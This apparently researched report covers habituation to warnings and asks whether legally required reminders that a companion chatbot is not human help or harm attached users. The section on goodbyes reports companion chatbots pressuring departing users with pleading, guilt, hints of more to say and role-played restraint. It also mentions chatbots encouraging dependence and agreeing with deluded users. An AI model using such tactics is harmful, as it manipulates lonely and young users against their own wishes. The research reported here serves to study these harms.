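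*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt by Busse and others to repeat an experiment on habituation to security warnings. They could not reproduce the original data, but unlike the original researchers, they paid participants. The payment may have made people more attentive, or the original effect may have been less reliable than it seemed.

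### Cigarette warnings over weeks and years

Cigarette pack warnings appear to lose their effect on attention and emotion before they lose their effect on behaviour. Brewer and colleagues compared picture warnings on smokers' own packs with text warnings, and questioned the smokers every week for four weeks. The pictures upset smokers less over time, and this reaction faded faster than the reaction to text warnings. Smokers in both groups also thought less about the harms of smoking, but their intentions to quit strengthened and they gave up more cigarettes. The weekly questions may have caused some of that improvement, since it occurred in both groups.

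Swayampakala, Thrasher and colleagues (2018), in *Over-Time Impacts of Pictorial Health Warning Labels*, found a similar pattern over two years. Every four months, they surveyed about 1,000 adult smokers in each of Canada and Australia, which had both just introduced new picture warnings. Over time, smokers paid less attention to the warnings but reported thinking more about the harms and forgoing more cigarettes because of them. But Canada had also put leaflets about quitting inside the packs, and Australia had also removed the branding.

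Over longer periods, the other responses faded too. Li, Borland and colleagues (2015), in *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia*, followed smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for up to five years after new warnings appeared, and the warnings' impact declined in all three countries. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reports that before the UK introduced new warnings and plain packaging, 9.4 per cent of smokers there had forgone a cigarette because of the warnings. That rose to 11.7 per cent shortly afterwards and was 10.9 per cent about two years later, not clearly different from the peak.

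Surveys of current smokers may exaggerate this decline. Smokers who respond strongly to a warning are more likely to quit and so leave the sample. The remaining smokers would then seem less responsive even if nobody had grown used to the warning.

Little of this research involved teenagers. In Australia, Swayampakala and colleagues found that younger adult smokers' attention to the warnings fell less than older smokers' did, and that their other responses rose more. In *Australian School Student Perceptions of Effective Anti-tobacco Health Warnings*, many pupils called the pack warnings "gross" and thought they would put young people off, but a common criticism was that smokers had become desensitised to them. The pupils were mostly judging other people's reactions.

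### Changing the words or the look

Governments have long treated rotation as the remedy for overexposed warnings. In 1981 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, concluded that the single warning then on American cigarette packs was overexposed, outdated, abstract and not personally relevant, according to *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*. In 1984 Congress replaced it with four messages that manufacturers had to rotate, but those four stayed the same for decades. Canada has renewed its pictures twice, in 2012 and 2024. *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* describes the latest change, which also put warnings on the cigarettes themselves.

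The evidence for rotation is mixed. Australia alternated two sets of picture warnings, but Li and colleagues found this did not appear to slow the decline compared with a single set. They thought the size of the warnings might matter more. They compared countries whose warnings also differed in content, so their study is weaker evidence than the security experiments, which randomly assigned who saw changing warnings.

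New warnings can teach people about risks without restoring their emotional response. *Cross-sectional online survey of the impact of new tobacco health warnings* reports that after Colombia replaced its cigarette pack warnings, smokers' average score for negative emotion fell from 41 to 38, and their score for thinking about the warnings fell from 31 to 28. But they knew more about some of the risks in the new warnings. Their score for knowing that smoking causes anxiety rose from 60 to 64, and to 67 among those who had seen the new packs.

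Knowledge of a risk also seems to last longer than attention to the warning. In South Australia, smokers' recall of the first set of picture warnings declined in 2007, a year after they were introduced, and partly recovered in 2008. Their awareness of the health effects named on the packs hardly fell over the same period (*Smokers' recall of Australian graphic cigarette packet warnings*). However, awareness of particular risks did fall after a time, or once the warnings were gone, in other research cited by Tobacco in Australia (*The impact of graphic warnings in Australia*).

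Minnesota has moved away from varied warnings. A platform that cycled through the 42 sample messages in the state's February menu would have shown the teenager in the illustration each one about 14 times a month, compared with 600 times for the June text. Minnesota law, as published by the Revisor of Statutes, requires the state's commissioners to review the guidelines and revise them "as appropriate", but sets no schedule.

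Changing only the words might not help much, because people may not notice. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same message repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14 per cent noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. A platform that wanted people to keep reading the label would probably need to change its colour, shape or position as well. Minnesota's guidelines don't prescribe any of these, so a company could vary them, but it has little reason to make an unwelcome label harder to ignore.

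### Gambling pop-ups and personal messages

Another possible remedy is to personalize the message. Gambling sites are a good place to test this because they can tell players how much they have bet or lost. Some experiments have found that pop-ups help gamblers keep to a spending limit, but larger and more realistic tests have been disappointing.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior* (2023) reports two field experiments with 14,153 customers of two online gambling companies. The authority tested four kinds of pop-up for five to eight weeks. One told very active players how active they were and invited them to take a self-assessment test, and another showed players their wins and losses every fortnight. None of the pop-ups had a significant effect on how much people bet, how long they played or how many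 bets they placed, even among the quarter of players who bet the most.

Players could have seen the fortnightly statement only about four times, so it probably never changed their gambling, rather than losing its effect through habituation. *Information is not enough* reports a similar failure with a virtual slot machine, where pop-ups showing the percentage of money a player had lost did not prevent excessive gambling. A social media label that told a teenager she had opened the app 19 times today would be more personal than Minnesota's text and would change each time, but the gambling results suggest that she might read it with interest and carry on.

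The Danish experiments also found no sign of a backfire, since the pop-ups did not significantly increase gambling either.

### Less resistance, or more irritation

A teenager who stops noticing a label should also stop resenting it, because a message she no longer reads can't make her feel that her freedom is threatened. Repetition could therefore reduce both the resistance and the benefit.

The evidence for this is indirect. Li and colleagues found that smokers avoided the warnings less as the years passed, and that avoidance fell faster in Australia, where the warnings had pictures, than in the UK, where they were text. Cho and colleagues had found that angrier smokers were more likely to avoid warnings, so smokers may have become less angry over time. They may instead have stopped noticing the warnings enough to bother hiding them. Neither explanation suggests that years of repetition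 made smokers more defiant.

After a hundred showings, a New York teenager may no longer take in the words on the three-hour label, but she still has to wait thirty seconds. The label could then annoy her while providing little benefit. When 58 online gamblers saw pop-ups as they played, most found them disturbing and irritating. Researchers have not established whether that irritation grows with more interruptions or fades as people get used to them.

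The wait may also keep reducing use after the words have stopped working. After six weeks, users of one sec were still making fewer attempts to open their chosen apps, though they had chosen to be interrupted. Minnesota's label has no minimum wait, so it depends more on users continuing to think about the choice it offers. A teenager who has tapped "continue" several hundred times may do so as automatically as she opens the app.

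She may also carry the habit over to other warnings. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) describes research in which people who had grown used to one message also responded less to new ones that looked similar. If a state label resembles the screens that warn of scams or cover images of self-harm, tapping past the label hundreds of times could train teenagers to dismiss those more important warnings too. That would be a backfire even if their use of social media did not change, but nobody has tested it with these labels.

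The crisis number is the only part of Minnesota's warning that could benefit from repetition. A teenager might remember 988 after seeing it 600 times, much as smokers remembered the diseases on their packs after they stopped paying attention to the pictures. But the number comes at the end of the 49-word text, so she would have to read that far a few times before she learned to tap past the warning.

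## How reminders affect people attached to an AI companion

New York and California require companion apps to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human, which most users already know. Legislators hope that keeping this in mind will make people less dependent on the chatbot. Two researchers argue that the reminders may do nothing to prevent dependence and could make the loneliest users feel worse.

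Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University made this argument in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the article, and Campos-Castillo explained it in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026).

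### Why a true statement might do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to studies in which people became attached to a chatbot even though they knew it was not human. If users already know this, a reminder gives them no new reason to keep their distance, and it might even draw them closer. Campos-Castillo says people confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge them, tease them or turn their whole school against them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

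The reminder could also sadden someone who gets comfort from a chatbot, by drawing attention to the fact that no person is offering it. Laestadius warns that reminding an isolated user "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, the reminder might make a suicidal user want to join the chatbot in its own reality.

Some of these claims have much better support than others.

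| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attached users already know that the chatbot is not human | Interviews and online posts, and an experiment with another kind of chatbot |
| Knowing this does not prevent attachment | Interviews and online posts |
| People confide in a chatbot because it is not human | Experiments with conflicting results |
| Confiding deepens attachment | A three-week experiment supports it, but a year-long survey found no such link |
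| A reminder saddens isolated users | Users' accounts of sadness, but not of sadness after a reminder |
| A reminder could contribute to a suicide | Inference from individual deaths |

### What users already know

About three quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion, and a third use one for social relationships, according to a survey cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The definition of a companion is broad and includes general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers use them to share feelings or talk about their day.

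People attached to an AI companion usually seem to know that it is an AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that people considered these conversations emotionally meaningful even though they knew the AI was artificial. One person had cried to an AI character during a depressive moment and found it comforting. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot care about you while feeling connected to it. It quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was an AI but said that "she does genuinely make me happy".

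Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers who relied too heavily on companion chatbots. These teenagers also described feeling guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress, even though they knew the AI was artificial.

These accounts show that people can know a companion is an AI and still become attached to it. The knowledge may still make a difference, because someone who kept it in mind and so never became attached would have little to write about in an online discussion of attachment. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often people are reminded.

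No published trial appears to have tested how reminders affect people attached to an AI companion. The closest is an experiment on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). Participants exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support a government policy. One group saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. A control group saw neither.

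The label had almost no effect. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label. The chatbot moved participants' opinions by about 13 points out of 100 whether or not they saw a label. Participants who saw the label felt about as warmly towards the chatbot as those who did not, and the results rule out a difference of more than about 5 points out of 100.

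This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's claim that people learn nothing new from a reminder. The banner was also more prominent than the line of text that would satisfy New York's law, so weak presentation can't explain the result. But the participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes and had no attachment that a reminder could weaken or disturb. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask whether the label made anyone sad or lonely.

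### Whether people confide more in a machine

Some evidence supports the claim that people open up to a chatbot because it is not human. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, cite research suggesting that people feel less judged by an artificial agent than by a person and tell it more about themselves. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that humanlike features sometimes make people disclose less to a counselling chatbot. In an experiment summarised in *From robots to chatbots*, people told a chatbot less when its interface gave it a visual presence.

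Another experiment found the opposite. In *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Dolan (2025) describes how 22 adults each chatted with two identical scripted chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

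The study had only 22 participants, and its questions covered work, health, social life and goals. Fear of judgement probably matters more when a teenager wants to talk about something shameful, such as self-harm or a crush on a friend's boyfriend. Participants also expressed stronger emotions to D12, even though they wrote less. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that people confide in chatbots because the chatbots are not human, but it doesn't refute it for the conversations that worry Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

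Their argument also has an internal tension, because users who already know that the chatbot is a machine should not trust it with more secrets just because they are told again. A reminder could have that effect only by making them think about what they already know. But a user who thinks about how the chatbot can't gossip may also think about how it can't care, which might make her confide less. Nobody has measured which thought a reminder tends to prompt.

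### Whether confiding deepens attachment

Campos-Castillo points to decades of research showing that sharing secrets builds closeness between people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week study that found a similar effect with chatbots. When a chatbot appeared to reveal more about itself, this led people to reveal more in return and to feel more intimacy with it. But the researchers varied the chatbot's disclosures, so people may have felt closer because it seemed to open up to them, rather than because they had opened up to it.

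In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companion users, participants expressed dependence after describing their problems and receiving support. The chatbots' replies may have encouraged this dependence. One participant's romantic companion answered, "it hurts to see you remain stuck".

The best long-term evidence does not fit so well. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were one standard deviation above average in how intensively they used the app at the start were confiding about 0.28 standard deviations more a year later. However, users who had confided more at the start were not using the app more intensively a year later, and were not clearly more likely to use it for companionship.

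This suggests that heavy use leads people to confide more than confiding leads them to heavy use. The evidence is not conclusive, because almost two thirds of the original participants did not return, and a yearly survey would miss closeness that grew and faded within a few months. But if this interpretation is right, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have less reason to worry that reminders will deepen dependence by prompting people to confide. Limiting long sessions might then help users more than reminding them that the chatbot is an AI.

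### The users with the fewest friends

An earlier survey by the same research group, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, shows who might be at risk. According to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, it covered 1,131 Character.AI users recruited through the research site Prolific, 244 of whom donated their chats. Just under 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but slightly more than half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80 per cent of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. Many people whom a reminder might affect therefore don't think they came looking for a companion.

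Heavy users with few friends or relatives to confide in tended to have lower wellbeing, particularly if companionship was their main reason for using the app. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with the chatbot also tended to have lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing.

According to Stanford's headline, companions may worsen loneliness, but a single survey can't establish that, because unhappy people may seek out chatbots and have more troubles to tell them. The year-long follow-up partly addresses this by accounting for how participants were doing at the start. Those who remained heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower wellbeing. The effect was very small, about 0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up also measured chatbot use and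 time with people at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Reminders could do the most harm to users who have nobody else to talk to. But those users also seem to do worst when they use companions heavily, so leaving out the reminders may not protect them.

### Whether the reminder itself hurts

The argument that reminders backfire depends mainly on the claim that they make isolated people sadder. The evidence comes from people describing sadness that no reminder had prompted. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that it felt like having no one else. A reminder could bring that thought to mind more often, or it could add little for someone who is already thinking it.

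Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which a chatbot comforts its users but also saddens them because it is not human. Researchers drew the idea from posts in a Replika forum, where bittersweet feelings accompanied intimate conversations. But users were also more often afraid when a chatbot seemed to have a mind of its own, and a reminder might reassure them.

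A reminder may also feel jarring because it is boilerplate. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* describes how standardised replies can spoil the feeling of authenticity people want from these conversations. A legally required notice will look much the same each time, and it may appear just as a user is describing a bereavement.

Reminders might also make the chatbot seem less human, and some users might benefit less from it as a result. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 70 regular Replika users, who on average rated its effect on their self-esteem at 5.6 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 very helpful. Users who saw their chatbot as more conscious and humanlike reported greater benefits.

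That is a weak basis for predicting harm. The researchers recruited mostly through a forum for Replika users, where disappointed customers are probably scarce, and people who benefit from a companion may come to see it as more human as a result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The trial found no overall difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. Within the chatbot group, people who saw the companion as more humanlike again reported larger benefits for their dealings with other people. Since the chatbot had no benefit on average, a reminder would have had little average benefit to remove. But the participants were given a companion for the trial, and someone who has relied on one for two years may have a larger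 benefit to lose.

The fear that reminders could contribute to suicide rests on individual deaths. Campos-Castillo told UW-Milwaukee that a young person who died had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot. In Higley's interview, she said it is unclear whether interest in alternate realities leads young people to risky chatbot use, or whether stress and mental illness drive both. Neither account describes a reminder preceding a death, so the link between reminders and suicide is a hypothesis.

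An ordinary trial could not test whether reminders contribute to deaths or suicide attempts. If they did so in one user out of 10,000, a trial that showed reminders to 1,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of recording no such case. Researchers could instead measure hopelessness and loneliness shortly after a reminder, when a harmful effect should be easiest to detect.

### A chatbot that admits it has no feelings

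The main experiment on adolescents tested something stronger than a reminder, because it also changed the chatbot's tone. Kim and colleagues recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Of the young people, 58 per cent had used a companion app. They read two conversations in which a chatbot helped a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot wrote like a friend, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

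The young people rated the friendly chatbot at 3.6 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.8 for the neutral one (*d* about 0.6). They also found the friendly chatbot more humanlike, likeable and trustworthy. They rated it slightly more helpful, but that difference was not statistically significant. An honest chatbot can therefore feel less close to a young teenager without seeming much less useful, which is roughly what the legislators want.

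Yet the experiment doesn't show that a reminder would achieve this. The neutral chatbot mentioned its lack of feelings once and differed from the friendly one in almost every other line, so tone may account for most of the difference in people's responses. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which changed the chatbot's label but not its replies, people felt just as warmly towards it. An app could comply with the reminder laws by showing a line of text every three hours while its chatbot still writes "I care" in between.

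Two thirds of the young people who expressed a preference chose the friendly chatbot, and 14 per cent chose the neutral one. Parents were twice as likely to prefer the neutral one (29 per cent). Adolescents who chose the friendly chatbot were more anxious and stressed than those who chose the neutral one, and their family relationships were worse by about half a standard deviation.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could take this as support, since the young people who most want warmth might also feel its loss most. A legislator could equally conclude that the warm style attracts the teenagers most likely to come to depend on it. Both interpretations are limited because participants read and rated someone else's conversation, and none of them lost a companion they already cared about.

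### Who might need telling

Young children are the clearest exception to the claim that users already know an AI is not a person. Guingrich and Graziano describe interviews with 18 families that owned a Google Home smart speaker. The children were more likely than the adults to treat it as a member of the family and to think that it had thoughts and feelings, and those aged 5 to 7 became emotionally attached to it. Kim and colleagues cite work in which explaining what an AI is reduced even young children's trust in it and how close they felt to it. They also cite interviews in which parents and experts recommended a short notice at the start saying that the AI is not a person and has no feelings.

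The second half of that notice may matter more for teenagers. A 13-year-old can know that her companion is a computer program and still believe that it misses her when she is at school. A reminder that she is not talking to a human doesn't address that belief.

A chatbot can make some adults' confusion or delusions worse. According to *Technological folie à deux*, an article on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, people judge chatbots as they judge other people, so they tend to underestimate how readily a chatbot agrees with them and may take its confident tone as a sign that it is right. A reminder gives a confused or delusional user an outside check, but it may not be enough, because someone who believes a secret mind is speaking through the chatbot already accepts that the speaker is not human. Telling that person that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would address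 the error more directly, though no one seems to have tested this in a trial.

Disclosure also stops companies from presenting a chatbot as a person. The 22 adults who met "Sam" suspected he wasn't human and still told him more than they told D12, which suggests that introducing a chatbot as human can influence even people who doubt it. That is a reason to require an honest notice at the start, whatever effect repeating it has.

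California's reminder to minors also suggests taking a break, and this advice could help without correcting a belief. A teenager who has chatted for three hours without stopping has probably put off sleep, homework or seeing friends, so a prompt to stop may help even if she finds the sentence about AI insulting. Evidence from social media suggests the effect would be modest unless the prompt made her wait or choose. In a companion app, the chatbot can also reply when she tries to leave, an obstacle that TikTok's prompt did not face.

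### When the chatbot answers a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, especially after a long conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how chatbots reply to these goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had an AI model play the user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app.

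On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 and Replika at 31. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

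To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the type of reply each person received.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
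| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-played restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the starting point was close to zero. Even the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a polite farewell did.

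Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while pressure made some angry enough to write back in protest, so psychological reactance against the chatbot led to more messages rather than fewer. One participant called the reply "a little creepy". Among those who kept writing, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent were polite.

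Guilt did not explain why these participants stayed, but they had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, and guilt may matter more in long relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions' messages made them feel responsible for the chatbot's emotional wellbeing, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Namvarpour and colleagues also found guilt and a sense of obligation among teenagers. An attached teenager might therefore stay much longer than 80 seconds.

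An app could undo a break reminder with its next message. Suppose a notice at 11 p.m. prompts a 14-year-old to write that she is going to bed. If the chatbot replies that it has one more thing to tell her and she stays up, the app has still complied with the law. Researchers have not tested reminders and emotional appeals together, and De Freitas and colleagues studied only adults. They also published their findings before the New York and California laws took effect, so some apps may have changed their chatbots since. Still, a rule against pressuring users who try to leave would address the problem more directly than more frequent reminders, and it would not require showing lonely users a message. Campos-Castillo lists limits on persuasive design among the policies that governments are considering.

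### Better timing and better words

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when apps should send reminders, when they should hold them back and how to word them. They expect a reminder to do the least harm during a light conversation and the most when a user turns to the chatbot because she feels alone.

Existing laws leave some room for this, because an app may send a reminder before the three hours are up. If a user has been chatting for two hours about a television series, the app could remind her then and restart the clock, so a reminder would be less likely to interrupt her an hour later, when she may be talking about her parents' divorce. The app would have to infer her mood from her messages and would sometimes be wrong. It could not legally postpone the reminder past three hours, even if she was in distress.

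Holding back a reminder may not be the right response to distress anyway. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis. A user who is thinking of hurting herself needs to know that the chatbot can't come to her or call a friend. A better message might tell her this and give her a way to reach a person who can help. The Stanford researchers are considering a similar approach, in which an app would direct users to human support when their messages suggest that they need it, as well as limits on use.

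Other wording might reduce the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group of participants the same label as the second, together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that aim. The chatbot moved their opinions by 6 points instead of 13. They rated it about 5 points colder but did not become clearly angrier. On a companion app, an equivalent notice might say that the company makes more money the longer the user stays. It would tell many users something they had not considered, as the *truth* campaign did with cigarettes. But a person who thinks of her companion as a friend might find that notice more painful than a reminder that the companion is a machine.

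Namvarpour and colleagues recommend changing the relationship itself by giving teenagers control over what a companion remembers and how intimate it becomes, and by helping them disengage in a healthy way. These measures would apply throughout the relationship, whereas a notice every three hours reaches only teenagers in very long sessions.

Researchers could compare some of these options fairly soon by randomly assigning adults who already use companions to receive no reminder, the plain statement, or a statement that also suggests contacting someone they know. They would need to ask about loneliness both the same evening and weeks later, since brief sadness might be worth accepting if it led people to call a friend. They would also need to decide in advance to analyse isolated users separately, because the average could hide harm to people with nobody to call.
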